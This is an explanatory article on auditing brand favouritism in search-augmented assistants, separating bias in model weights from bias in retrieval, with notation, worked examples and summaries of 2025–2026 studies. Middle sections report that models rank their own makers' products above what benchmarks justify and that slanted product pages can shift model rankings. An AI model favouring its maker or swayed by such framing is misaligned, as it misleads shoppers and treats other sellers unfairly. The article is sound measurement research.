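# Separating retrieval-layer bias from parametric bias in search-augmented assistants

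## How an assistant that searches the web can come to favour a brand

A search-augmented assistant is a language model that can search the web, or a store of documents, before it answers, and that usually links its sources. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity all work this way. When people ask which insurance, hotel or running shoe to choose, these assistants reply with a short list of names and reasons. An ordinary search engine would return pages of links, so a company missing from the first page could still appear on a later one, but a company missing from the assistant's list does not appear at all.

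Favouritism here means a consistent advantage for a brand, product or publisher that differences in merit or relevance do not explain. It may come from parametric bias, a preference the model learned in training and holds in its weights. It may also come from retrieval-layer bias, in which the search returns sources that favour the brand or puts those sources first. Someone who sees only the finished answer cannot tell which bias caused the favouritism, and both can affect the same answer. Most of the experiments that try to separate them date from 2026 and concern shopping questions.

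### From the question to the answer

When a user asks "which moisturiser should I buy?", the model may already favour some brands before it searches. Its developer trained it to predict how text continues by adjusting billions of internal numbers, the weights, using a huge collection of text, the training data. The model is more likely to name a brand that appeared often and favourably in that text. The brands and websites that a model names for a question when it cannot search are its prior. *Cultural Encoding in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on 1,909 English-language queries, Chinese models mentioned Chinese brands 96.8% of the time, while models from elsewhere did so 31.2% of the time. Different training data is the most likely reason for this gap. The two groups were much closer for Western brands, at 81.3% and 72.1%.

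The assistant then has to decide whether to search. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT may search when it judges that current information would improve the response, and users can also choose search themselves. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) put Italian shopping questions to three engines with search available. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 searched in 98% of calls and Perplexity's Sonar in all of them, but Gemini 3.6 Flash searched in only 44%. More than half of Gemini's answers therefore came from the model's weights alone, and a moisturiser launched after its training could not appear in them.

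If the model does search, it seldom passes on the user's words unchanged. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers. This query rewriting allows the model's prior to influence the search. The model can add a brand it already knows to the query, as Monaco and colleagues observed GPT doing, and the search will then find pages about that brand. The language of the question can also affect which brands the assistant names. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) found that global suppliers dominated when the question was in English, while the same model named a local supplier in every run when asked about the same category in the local language. Queries in another language match different pages, but changing the language may also bring out different associations in the model's weights.

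A retriever searches an index, a searchable copy of part of the web, for candidate pages that match the queries. Keyword matching scores a page by which of the query's words it contains, giving rare words more weight. Embedding similarity turns the query and each page into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, and scores a page by how close its list is to the query's. Neither method can find a page that is not in the index. ChatGPT's shopping research feature reads retailers' product pages directly, and OpenAI offers an allowlisting process to merchants who want to make sure they can appear. A small skincare firm that doesn't know about the process may be absent for reasons unrelated to the quality of its products.

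The reranker reorders the retrieved documents before the model reads them. Its order matters because the model reads only some of what the search found, and an advantage at this step may have begun in someone else's ranking. The trade publication Search Engine Land reported that an early version of ChatGPT's shopping results listed merchants mainly in the order set by the third-party companies that supplied the data, and that ChatGPT did not reorder them by price, shipping or return policy. A shop that the data supplier favoured would have come first in ChatGPT as well. According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, product results are not ads.

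The ordering step leaves a small source set, the documents or excerpts that the model has available when it writes. In the Italian audit, answers had an average of 4.6 sources for GPT, 5.3 for Gemini and 9.0 for Perplexity. One slanted article can strongly influence an answer based on so few sources, and comparison articles are often slanted on purpose. In *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly*, Alhamoud tested 19 influence techniques from research on advertising and communication on seven models, across ten kinds of consumer product. The framing shifted every model's product rankings. A review that flatters one moisturiser can therefore bias the answer towards it, even if the model had no existing bias for or against the brand.

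The model's prior can influence the recommendation again while the model writes its answer. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave three commercial models skincare products that looked identical apart from the brand, and the models recommended only the well-known brands. A retriever or reranker could not have caused this, because the information about each product was the same.

Finally, the assistant attaches links to its sources. It can mention a brand in the answer's text without citing the brand's own site, or cite the site without mentioning the brand. Monaco and colleagues checked the sources behind the brands mentioned by the engines they tested, and in 36.2% of the checked mentions the name appeared only on third-party pages. The assistant can therefore recommend the moisturiser but link to a magazine instead of the maker. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping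 Your Competitors Win*, lilyraynyc describes the opposite case, in which companies publish "best of" lists with themselves at the top, and the assistant cites the list but recommends the competitors on it and leaves the publisher out.

### Favouritism and merit

A brand's advantage is sometimes deserved, as when an assistant keeps recommending a moisturiser that irritates fewer people and costs less than its rivals. Monaco and colleagues use a criterion they call "equal rank at equal content" to isolate the part of an advantage that merit does not explain. Two product pages that are identical except for the names on them should get the same rank from a model, so any difference in rank comes from the names.

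They also raise the main objection to it. Established brands often come with more consumer trust, better quality control and more satisfied customers, so an assistant that ranks them higher may be giving the average shopper what that shopper wants. One can take this objection further than they do. Any seller can claim on a product page that a cream suits sensitive skin, but the claim is somewhat more believable from a brand that has had customers for thirty years. On this view, the same text is stronger evidence when it comes from such a brand, and a model that ignored the name would discard useful information.

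A model's knowledge of a brand depends heavily on how much people have written about it, and age and advertising raise that amount just as quality does. A firm founded after the model's training has no record in the weights. In Chu and Hou's results, the well-known brands' monopoly vanished as soon as the models were given any signal of quality, and product characteristics explained 82% of the variance in rankings. The name worked as a tie-breaker, roughly as it might for a cautious human shopper. But shoppers break ties differently from one another, while a model that breaks every tie the same way gives one brand all the sales, even if that brand is only slightly more likely to be the better one. The equal-content criterion is best read as a measure of how much the name matters. Whether that much is unfair depends on how well the name predicts quality, which a name swap does not measure.

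An assistant can fail the criterion through either of two biases. Popularity bias favours better-known brands over lesser-known ones, while familiarity bias favours any brand the model recognises over one it does not. Suppose three moisturisers have identical pages, but one comes from a global company, one from a small regional maker that appeared occasionally in the training data, and one from a firm that opened last month. Under popularity bias, the global brand beats the regional one. Under familiarity bias, both beat the newcomer and may well tie with each other.

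### Two audits of what models recommend

Outside the laboratory, products rarely have equal content, so auditors need another measure of merit. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, studied recommendations of AI models, which have public test scores. They asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank the companies' products for coding, mathematics, scientific reasoning, general knowledge and operational tasks, then compared the rankings with the products' benchmark results. The models placed their own makers' products 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks justified, equivalent to one place in every five rankings. OpenAI's models showed the strongest tendency. Benchmarks leave out price and ease of use, so some of the difference could reflect other merits, though it would be a coincidence if those merits led all three companies' models to favour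 their own makers.

Their abstract does not report whether search was on, so the figure cannot be attributed to either the weights or retrieved pages. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found, over five studies and about 20,000 queries, that four widely used models paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives. The effect vanished when the researchers used the models through programming interfaces, where the models often did not clearly recognise what they were. When the researchers told one model that it was another, the preference followed the assigned identity. Self-promotion may therefore depend on a line in a company's instructions to its chatbot, as well as on training. It can also be far larger than 0.2 positions. *The Quiet Bundling* (freesystems) found that, in programming tasks where the models had a free choice, Claude used the software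 kit of its maker, Anthropic, more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex used OpenAI's almost always.

In a broader audit of national preferences, *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) put 2,070 questions on ten topics to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They had GPT-4o generate the questions for nine kinds of user, such as the budget-conscious or the environmentally minded, and checked them by hand. They asked each question in a fresh chat and extracted the top five recommendations. The favourites hardly changed with the kind of user. All three models put Tesla in their top five for about nine in ten electric-car questions. Averaged over topics, each model included its single favourite in 70 to 76% of answers.

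To measure national tilt, the researchers counted how many of the top-five places went to each region and took the logarithm of the ratio, log[(US places + 0.5) / (other region's places + 0.5)], adding 0.5 to avoid dividing by zero. They then averaged this over the nine user groups. A score of zero means parity. For running shoes, GPT scored 1.48 against Europe, or about 4.4 American places for every European one, and DeepSeek scored 1.11, or about three to one. In most comparisons, the American models significantly favoured American names, and DeepSeek also favoured them, though usually less strongly.

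It is harder to say how much of this is favouritism. GPT's score for American laptops against European ones was 4.96, a ratio of more than a hundred to one, but Europe has hardly any large laptop makers to recommend. For running shoes, the researchers compared the results with a top ten of four American, three European and three Asian companies. That comparison suggests a tilt, but the list ranks footwear companies by revenue, not running shoes by quality. The results also depend on which regions are compared. An earlier version of the study, *Are They Playing Favourites?* by Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, also compared American names with all others combined, over a larger set of topics. American names still came out ahead overall, by about 3.2 to 1 on Gemini and 2.6 to 1 on GPT, but DeepSeek's overall tilt was no longer statistically significant, nor was the tilt for electric cars on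 any of the three models.

Rienecker and colleagues think the cause is mostly English-language, America-centred training data. They may be right, but their study cannot show it because they do not report whether search was on in these chats. The chats took place in March 2025, when ChatGPT could already search the web. The researchers worked from Sweden and asked everything in English. A search engine that answers English queries with American pages could have produced much the same lists, including the American phone companies that all three models recommended most often to a user with a Swedish internet address.

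### Why the origin matters

Each source of bias needs a different fix, made by different people. Whoever runs the index or the reranker can change it without touching the model, sometimes quickly. Amazon's conventional product search shows how large such a change can be. Waldfogel (2024) found that the ranking gap between Amazon's own products and comparable ones became about ten positions less favourable to Amazon in October 2023, one month after the European Union designated the company a "gatekeeper" subject to special competition rules. An American antitrust suit had also just begun, so the timing does not show which of the two caused the change, but a ranking that had favoured one seller evidently could change within weeks.

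A regulator's order to make the reranker neutral would not correct a preference in the model's weights. Only the developer can retrain the model, and the order would not help a moisturiser that the model leaves out whenever it answers without searching. If the slant is in the web pages, publishers and the search companies that decide which pages to trust have to correct it. According to lilyraynyc, Google has already changed how its AI answers treat self-promoting lists. The moisturiser's maker can open its site to the assistant's crawler, seek coverage on the pages that assistants retrieve, or wait for the next model to learn about the brand. The best choice depends on where the bias lies, so the company needs a test that changes one part of the system while the rest stays fixed.

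## What each comparison measures

Suppose an assistant recommends the same brand in 70% of its answers when shoppers ask for a moisturiser for dry skin. To find out why, an experimenter can switch off the search tool, hide the brand's name or replace the retrieved documents, and then count the recommendations again. Each change gives a different number, and the numbers are easy to confuse, so some notation helps to distinguish them.

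Let M(k,S) be the chance that the assistant recommends the brand when it answers from source set S. The value of k is 1 when the model recognises the brand's name and 0 when the experimenter has masked that name and its rivals' names, for example by writing "Brand C" throughout the documents and translating the label back afterwards. S1 contains the sources returned for the model's own queries. S0 contains those returned for neutral queries, which include the shopper's request but none of the model's knowledge about brands. "None" means that the model answers without searching.

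Ordinary use produces only M(1,S1), with search on, and M(1,none), with search off. The experimenter has to construct the other terms. To get M(0,S1), the experimenter records the pages the model found, masks the names in them and gives the masked pages to the same model in a fresh session. The answer shows how the model would treat those pages if it did not know whose products they described.

A source set includes the order of the documents as well as their content. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) had ten models search small collections of fictional documents, and swapped the positions of two documents on the first page of results. Putting the misleading document first raised the share of answers that adopted its claim by 7.6 to 66 percentage points in nine of the models. When the models were given all the evidence in full and did not search,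 Xiao and Yu detected an effect of order in only one. The two set-ups are not exactly comparable, because a searching model saw only a short snippet until it opened a page, but the result suggests that pasting documents into a prompt can give a different M from live search.

### An invented example

In this invented example, an assistant picks one of five equally good moisturisers, so each brand's fair share is 20%. For one well-known brand, M(1,none) = 60%, M(1,S1) = 70%, M(1,S0) = 55%, M(0,S1) = 45% and M(0,S0) = 35%. Each test is the difference between two of these values, or between one of them and the fair share.

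| Test | Difference | Result in points |
|---|---|---|
| Search on against search off | M(1,S1) − M(1,none) | 70 − 60 = 10 |
| The model's own queries against neutral ones | M(1,S1) − M(1,S0) | 70 − 55 = 15 |
| Name visible against masked, pages from the model's own queries | M(1,S1) − M(0,S1) | 70 − 45 = 25 |
| Name visible against masked, pages from neutral queries | M(1,S0) − M(0,S0) | 55 − 35 = 20 |
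| Sources alone against the fair share | M(0,S0) − 20 | 35 − 20 = 15 |

The search-on and search-off comparison is the easiest to run. *Understanding Mobile App Recommendation Dynamics in General-Purpose LLMs* (2025) used it to test commercial models, asking for app recommendations with and without their providers' search tools. In the invented example, the comparison gives a difference of 10 points, which is the net result of two opposite changes. Reading neutral pages lowers the brand from 60 to 55, because the pages offer other brands to consider, and the model's own queries then raise it from 55 to 70. The small net difference therefore doesn't show that search has little effect or that memory accounts for the rest. If the search-off figure had been 70, the difference would have been zero, even though the assistant treated its sources the same way.

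The amount to explain is the excess over the fair share, 70 − 20 = 50 points. One way to divide it is to start from the normal search-on answer and remove one influence at a time. Replacing the model's queries with neutral ones lowers the brand from 70 to 55, so the queries account for 15 points. Also masking the name lowers it to 35, so the name accounts for 20. The last 15 points come from the sources, which favour this brand even with neutral queries and no names, perhaps because more of them praise its product or because the reranker puts the favourable ones first.

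The experimenter could also mask the name first, which takes the brand from 70 to 45. Neutral queries then take it to 35. In this order, the name accounts for 25 points and the queries for 10, while the sources still account for 15.

Both divisions are arithmetically correct. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, give the general argument for bank forecasts, where analysts replace one year's inputs with the next year's, one at a time. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so the steps always add up to the total change. But if the effect of one input depends on another, each input's share depends on the order of replacement.

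How much of a gap is attributed to the instructions can depend heavily on whether one changes the instructions or the model first. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave the same 1,000 user prompts to several OpenAI models and counted how many led to a web search. Under its own standing instructions, o4-mini searched for 634 prompts, and GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140. When the researchers gave each model the other's instructions, o4-mini searched for 478 and GPT-5.3-chat for 169. Starting from o4-mini, the instructions account for 156 of the 494-prompt gap if one changes them first, but only 29 if one changes the model first. The model accounts for most of the gap in either order, so the order does not affect the researchers' conclusion that the models' own decisions dominate.

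### The interaction, and the part that traces to the model

In the moisturiser example, the name is worth 25 points when the model reads pages found with its own queries, and 20 points when it reads neutral ones. The 5 points between these figures are the interaction:

M(1,S1) − M(0,S1) − M(1,S0) + M(0,S0) = 70 − 45 − 55 + 35 = 5.

Such an interaction could arise if the model's queries return an article that praises the brand, and the model gives that praise more weight because it already recognizes the brand. The 5 points disappear if either the article or the recognition is missing. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) illustrates this with instant coffee. A cup needs both powder and water, so it would be odd to credit all the pleasure of drinking it to whichever was added last.

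Reporting the interaction separately gives 20 points to the name, 10 to the queries, 5 to the interaction between them and 15 to the sources. Mei and Lin discuss another solution, the Shapley value, which averages each input's share over all possible orders. Here it gives 22.5 points to the name and 12.5 to the queries. The average is convenient for reporting a single figure per cause, but it splits the interaction by convention and adds no information about the assistant.

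The interaction also affects how much the repairs would lower the brand. Neutral queries alone would lower it by 15 points, and masking alone would lower it by 25. Together they would lower it by 35, not 40, because either repair alone removes the same 5 joint points.

Those 35 points are attributed to the model in either order, because both calculations have the same endpoints, M(1,S1) at 70 and M(0,S0) at 35. All 35 depend on the model's knowledge of the brand, so they originate in its weights, but between 10 and 15 of them reach the answer through the search. An auditor who inspected only the retrieved pages would see that they favoured the brand and might blame the search engine for a preference that began in the model's queries.

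The figure of 35 applies when the assistant has documents to read. If the calculation went through the search-off answer instead, the name would raise the brand from its fair share of 20 to 60 (+40 points), neutral pages would lower it to 55 (−5), and the model's own queries would raise it to 70 (+15). Memory matters more when the model has no documents, so its effect without search is a poor estimate of its effect on an answer written from sources. To explain search-on answers, the experimenter should keep the documents in place and vary the name and the queries.

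### Retrieval depends on the model

The name and the source set vary separately in the notation, but they are connected in a working assistant because the model's prior influences its queries. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, found that ChatGPT's model writes a brand into its searches much more often when the brand is in its prior. Two assistants with the same search engine can therefore read different pages, so differences between their finished answers can come from the model, the sources, or both.

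How often the model searches also affects the comparison. In the experiment by Amani and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for 825 of the 1,000 prompts and GPT-5.3-chat for 140. Suppose the invented moisturiser assistant searched in only 14% of its answers when search was available. It would recommend the brand in 0.14 × 70 + 0.86 × 60 = 61.4% of them, and the difference from search-off would shrink from 10 points to 1.4, even though its sources would be just as slanted. Keeping only the answers in which the model searched creates another problem, because the questions that trigger a search may be those on which its memory is weakest.

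Neutral queries are also hard to define. The simplest choice is to search for the shopper's exact words. But besides adding brands, the model's rewriting shortens the question and may add the current year, so M(1,S1) − M(1,S0) then measures the whole effect of query rewriting, including changes that make the search better. A stricter version keeps the model's queries and deletes only the brand names, but this leaves little to search for in a query like "[brand] against [brand] for dry skin". Also, not every brand in a query comes from memory. A model that searches several times may have gotten the name from a page that its first search returned, so the first query is the best evidence of which brands came from memory.

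### The web and the training data share the same skew

If many web pages praise a brand today, many pages in the training data probably did too, so it is difficult to separate memory from retrieval by looking at the answers alone. Monaco and colleagues found that when people searched Google for a brand's name ten times as often, the engines mentioned it in 0.87 more answers per hundred with search off and 0.89 more with search on. They infer that popular brands can reach the answer through the model's memory even when the engine searches.

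That is possible, but equal slopes do not show it. Two very different models could produce them, one that ignores everything it retrieves and one that follows its sources whenever it has any. With search off, both answer from memory and favour popular brands. With search on, the first still favours them from memory, while the second favours them because its sources do. If the web and the training data lean towards popular brands to the same degree, each model will have the same slope with search on as with search off. As Monaco and colleagues acknowledge, finding the brand's name in a retrieved page does not show that the page caused the mention, since the model might have mentioned the brand anyway.

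*Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of this bias in retrieval. The researchers, who work at a marketing firm, sorted 533 brands into five levels of prominence, using sources such as industry rankings and company registers. They then checked where each brand appeared when Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered commercial questions with search. Category leaders appeared somewhere in the search record for 77% of relevant questions, and regional companies for 3%. But the record includes the queries as well as the pages, so some of this gap may come from the model's memory.

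Epidemiologists ask how much of a treatment's effect passes through a mediator, an intermediate change in the body. Here, the treatment is the model's knowledge of the brand and the mediator is the source set. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives a formula for the interaction between treatment and mediator that has the same form as the 5-point calculation above. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* explains that such calculations assume no unmeasured common causes, which epidemiologists call confounders. A brand's fame is a confounder because it affects what the model knows, which pages exist and perhaps how good the product is. An audit that only observes answers cannot rule out this confounding, but an experimenter can by setting the name and the documents by hand, so that the brand's fame no longer determines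 which documents the model reads.

### Masking can fail

To obtain M(0,S), the experimenter hides the brand's name, but the text may still reveal the brand through a patented ingredient, a slogan or an unusual guarantee. Monaco and colleagues tested this by removing all names from 24 product pages and asking four models to identify the brand behind each. The models were right in 38% of their answers. They recognised both pages from the skincare brand The Ordinary every time, but never recognised four of the other pages. Chen and Koudas wrote new product profiles of equal length and automatically checked them for telltale names. ChatGPT's model still identified the well-known internet providers in 26–33% of cases and Gemini's in 52–56%, against about 10% by chance. Neither model ever identified the small software vendors.

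A leak makes the name look less important than it is. Suppose, in the moisturiser example, the model recognises the masked brand 38% of the time and then treats it as if the name were visible. The measured M(0,S0) would be 0.62 × 35 + 0.38 × 55 = 42.6 instead of 35. The apparent effect of the name would fall from 20 points to 12.4, and the other 7.6 points would be wrongly attributed to the sources. This is close to a worst case, since asking the model to guess a brand encourages recognition that might not occur while it is ranking products. Monaco and colleagues also found almost no relation between how often the models recognised a page and how much its true name helped it.

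Inventing the whole subject avoids the leak. Xiao and Yu generated fictional names, dates and relationships for each of their document collections, so the models had almost no relevant knowledge from training. In a study of brands, however, an invented firm has no reputation, and the experimenter still needs a real name for the comparison.

Telling the model to ignore what it learned in training is less reliable. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Shift*, instructed GPT-4o to rank products using only the snippets provided. This instruction may reduce the influence of memory, but the names stay visible, so k is still 1. When Chen and Koudas told ChatGPT's model that product names were random and carried no information, its rankings still depended on the names.

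The number of names the experimenter hides also matters. Masking all five moisturisers removes every brand's reputation, but masking only one leaves an unknown product among four familiar ones, so its fall in the ranking reflects the rivals' reputations as well as the loss of its own.

### Several models on one source set

Another test keeps the documents fixed and changes the model. If models A and B read the same set S in the same order, the difference M_A(1,S) − M_B(1,S) must come from the models. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) used this design to study gender bias. Every model became more biased when it retrieved from stereotyped documents and less biased when it retrieved from documents that contradicted the stereotypes. These shared shifts show the documents' influence. The models also differed in bias without any documents, and that difference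 came from the models.

The test is less informative when the models agree. If A and B both recommend the well-known moisturiser 70% of the time, the sources may favour it, or both models may have learned the same preference from similar web data. Agreement between models therefore does not rule out bias in their weights. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that preferences for particular information sources correlated strongly across models. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, likewise found that 12 models largely agreed on which websites and services to favour, even when the competing items met the same requirements and appeared in the same position.

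A disagreement shows that the models differ, but not necessarily in what they learned about brands during training. One may give more weight to whatever text comes first, as Chen and Koudas found for ChatGPT's model but not for Gemini's. If A and B still differ by the same amount after the experimenter masks the brand names, the cause is more likely to be how they process the text they are given than what they learned about the brands.

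### Measures for brands and rankings

Experimenters estimate the probability M(k,S) by counting. The mention rate is the share of answers that name the brand at least once. It can exceed the share that recommends the brand, because an answer may mention a product only to advise against it. Deciding which brands an answer recommends also introduces some error. Jack and colleagues gave this task to two language models and counted only the brands on which both agreed. The two models' lists of recommended brands for the same answers had an average overlap of only 0.65 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1.

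That scale is the Jaccard overlap, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of different items in both together: J(A,B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. If two answers each name five moisturisers and have three in common, they name seven different products in total. The overlap is 3/7, or 0.43, even though the shared products make up 60% of each answer's list. Similarly, if two days' source lists are the same length, an overlap of 0.35 means that just over half of each day's sources also appear on the other day, though *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) describes an overlap of 0.35 between two days' sources as a turnover of about 65%.

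Many answers cite nothing, so the comparison needs a rule for empty citation lists. Schulte and colleagues excluded a pair if both lists were empty and scored it as zero if only one was. Counting two empty lists as perfect agreement would make an engine that rarely searches look extremely stable.

Jaccard overlap ignores order, so studies of rankings need other measures. Rank change is the number of places that a product moves. If a moisturiser ranks third under its real name and fourth under an invented one, the change of name costs it one place. To summarise a whole list, Chen and colleagues ignore the direction of each movement and take the average distance:

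Δ = (1/|R|) × Σ |new rank of x − old rank of x|,

where the sum covers every item x in the original ranking R, and |R| is the number of items. If the top two of five products change places, the result is (1 + 1)/5 = 0.4. Upward and downward movements do not cancel in this average, so random reshuffling always makes it larger than zero. Longer lists also allow larger values.

Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings score around 0. Five products form ten pairs. If the top two swap places, nine pairs keep their order and one reverses, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

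### Identical repeats as the baseline

An assistant can give different answers to the same question because the model generates text partly at random and a small change in its search queries can bring back different pages. An experimenter who changes a brand name and sees the ranking move therefore needs to know how much the ranking moves when nothing is changed.

The sources and brands in an answer often change considerably when the same question is repeated. Schulte and colleagues put questions about running shoes, laptops, phone contracts and house sales to four engines, up to ten times each. Answers given within 24 hours of one another had an average overlap of 0.32 to 0.43 in cited sources and 0.33 to 0.48 in brands, depending on the topic. The sources overlapped about as little within a day as from one day to the next, so changes in the web explain little of the instability. *Quantifying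 Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) found that the median overlap in cited sources for repeated questions was about 0.3 on Gemini, 0.33 to 0.40 on SearchGPT, and 0.50 on Perplexity.

Jack and colleagues report an overlap of about 0.35 between the brands recommended by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Repeated answers from a single model overlapped by only 0.50 to 0.61, so that range is a better baseline than a perfect score of 1. Measured against it, the two companies' models differ by perhaps 0.15 to 0.26 more than a model differs from itself.

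The baseline has to come from the same conditions as the experiment. Chen and Koudas found that Kendall's tau between ChatGPT's rankings for two identical prompts was 0.75 when the model read fixed product profiles, 0.56 when it searched and 0.51 when it answered from memory. A tau of 0.6 after a name swap would suggest a real effect in a test with fixed profiles, but with search on, identical prompts differ by about that much anyway. To make their results comparable, Chen and Koudas divided the change after a swap or mask by the change between identical prompts. A ratio of 1 means that the intervention changed the rankings no more than repeating the prompt did. Revealing brand names to ChatGPT's model gave a ratio of 2.1.

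The number of repeats also determines how precisely an experimenter can measure a rate. Suppose the true figures for the moisturiser are 70% with search on and 60% with it off, and the experimenter asks the question ten times in each condition. The standard error of the difference, its typical error from chance alone, is √(0.7 × 0.3/10 + 0.6 × 0.4/10), or about 21 points, so the experimenter could not distinguish a 10-point difference from chance. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes about 180 answers in each condition.

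Schulte and colleagues recommend at least seven runs per question because, they say, the standard error of a brand's mention rate then falls below 10 points. By the usual formula for a proportion, seven runs give a standard error that low only for a brand that appears in fewer than about 8% or more than about 92% of answers. For a brand that appears in half the answers, the standard error is about 19 points.

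### The question as the unit of sampling

More repeats cannot make up for too few questions. Asking about moisturisers 10,000 times gives a precise result for moisturisers but no information about running shoes. Schulte and colleagues found that the average overlap between repeats was below 0.2 for some questions and above 0.8 for others. Answers to the same question resemble each other more than they resemble answers to other questions, so they are not independent evidence about shopping questions in general.

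If an effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of σ_q, and between repeats of one question with a standard deviation of σ_r, the standard error of its average over Q questions with n repeats each is

√(σ_q²/Q + σ_r²/(Qn)).

Increasing n shrinks only the second term. With 24 questions and effects that vary by 20 points from one question to another, the standard error cannot fall below 20/√24, or about 4 points, however often the experimenter repeats them. Monaco and colleagues collected 38,400 rankings in their main name-swap experiment, but they rightly treated the 24 questions behind those rankings as the sample.

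Jack and colleagues calculated the uncertainty with a bootstrap. A computer draws 24 questions at random from the original 24, allowing repeats, keeps all the answers to each question it draws, and recalculates the average effect. After 2,000 such draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. They also calculated intervals that treated every combination of answer and brand as a separate observation. They warn that these intervals are too narrow, and rely on the question-level bootstrap to compare models on a set of 50 questions.

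Pairing makes better use of a limited number of questions. The experimenter runs each question under both conditions, subtracts one result from the other, and averages the differences, as Xiao and Yu did with their document collections. A question for which the brand is always popular then adds nothing to the measured effect unless the intervention changes the brand's popularity. But neither pairing nor the bootstrap can correct a poor choice of questions. Chen and Koudas used questions written for particular companies in two American markets, and Monaco and colleagues built theirs from Italian search terms. A narrow interval in either study applies only to questions of that kind.

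## Asking the same questions with and without search

Monaco and colleagues based their 80 questions on phrases that people in Italy type into Google. They collected phrases about insurance, travel, fashion and beauty, and sport, and kept the commercial ones that named no brand. They then drew 20 per sector, mixing common and rare ones, and had a language model turn each into a question, such as which motorcycle insurance to choose.

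GPT, Gemini and Perplexity answered each of 80 questions on its own and then with each of three personas, which were short descriptions of a buyer placed before the question. In sport, the basic persona was a parent of young children who had just taken up exercise and wanted to spend as little as possible. In one variant the parent wanted the best value for money instead, and in the other the parent already did sport at an intermediate level. Each engine answered every version ten times with search on and ten times with it off. That made 80 × 4 × 2 × 10 × 3 = 19,200 answers, all from 14 October 2026.

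Another model listed the brands in each answer, and the researchers kept every brand that at least one engine had mentioned five or more times in a sector. This left 1,176 brands. To measure a brand's popularity they used v, the average number of Google searches for its name in Italy each month, and fitted a straight line:

mention rate = a + b × log₁₀(1 + v).

The slope b measures popularity bias as how many percentage points the mention rate rises when people search for a brand ten times as often. It was 0.87 with search off and 0.89 with search on. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.03 to 0.07, which rules out a large average effect of search. The researchers had expected a steeper slope with search off, when an engine answers from its training alone.

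A slope below one point can be large relative to most mention rates, which are tiny because an answer has room for only a few of these brands. The average rate was below 1% in the least popular fifth of brands and between 1.2% and 5.3% in the most popular fifth, depending on the engine. With search on, a brand in the top fifth appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand for its engine and sector.

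The overall slopes also hide some large changes in both directions:

| Engine | All sectors, off → on | Insurance, off → on | Sport, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.94 → 0.86 | 0.71 → 1.52 | 1.41 → 1.10 |
| Gemini | 1.34 → 1.37 | 2.95 → 3.25 | 1.38 → 1.38 |
| Perplexity | 0.34 → 0.43 | 0.06 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.45 |

Search significantly changed the advantage of popular brands in four of the 12 combinations of engine and sector, after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. It increased the advantage of popular insurers on GPT and Perplexity, and reduced the advantage of popular brands in sport on Perplexity and in travel on GPT. The overall difference of 0.02 averages these opposite effects, so it does not show that search leaves popularity bias unchanged in any particular market.

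Perplexity's insurance result is partly an effect of measuring in raw points. With search off, Perplexity almost never named an insurer, and when nearly every mention rate is close to zero, the slope must be too. With search on, it named them more often, and the slope rose. A famous insurer's relative advantage over an obscure one may have changed much less. When Monaco and colleagues compare mentions with citations, they adjust for this by dividing each rate by the average for its engine and sector, but they compare search on with search off in raw points.

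Adding a persona made more difference than turning search on or off. The slope was 0.98 without a persona, 0.80 with the basic persona and 0.85 with the variant that had a different attitude to price. The third persona's slope, 0.89, was not significantly lower than the slope without a persona. Monaco and colleagues suggest that a budget and a situation give the engine something to match brands against, so it relies less on listing the best-known names. In travel, fashion and sport, the search queries also contained a price word in 86–96% of calls with the two thriftiest personas, compared with 25–46% without a persona.

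### Whether memory or the web keeps popular brands ahead

Monaco and colleagues conclude that retrieval does not counteract the bias in the model's memory. The equal slopes would fit just as well if the engines were following a web as skewed as their memory, but the remedy would be different. Following its sources more closely would make a model fairer to small brands if its memory overrides those sources, but not if the web is equally skewed.

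Other results in the same study suggest that memory is not the only cause. The researchers compared pairs of answers to the same question. When the search queries behind two answers were more alike, so were the sources and the brands. On GPT, the relationship was almost as strong for brands as for sources, with slopes of 3.57 and 4.10 on a common scale. It remained when the researchers deleted brand names from the queries before comparing them, with a slope of 3.05 for brands. If brands came only from memory, the wording of a query about waterproof hiking shoes, for example, should have had little to do with them. Monaco and colleagues accept this point, and their hypothesis that queries would not affect the brands failed.

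A test of GPT-5 is consistent with the idea that the web is as skewed as the model's memory. Stan Ventures' *Google vs. ChatGPT Overlap* describes how a team led by Pavel Israelsky ran 1,000 American queries about car insurance, credit cards, hotel booking, online courses and web hosting, once with web access and once without. Brands from Google's first page appeared in ChatGPT's answers about 62% of the time, and web access hardly changed that figure. The model's memory evidently contained many of the brands that Google ranks highly, so reading the web would change its list very little. But the overall rate could also have stayed about the same while the particular brands changed.

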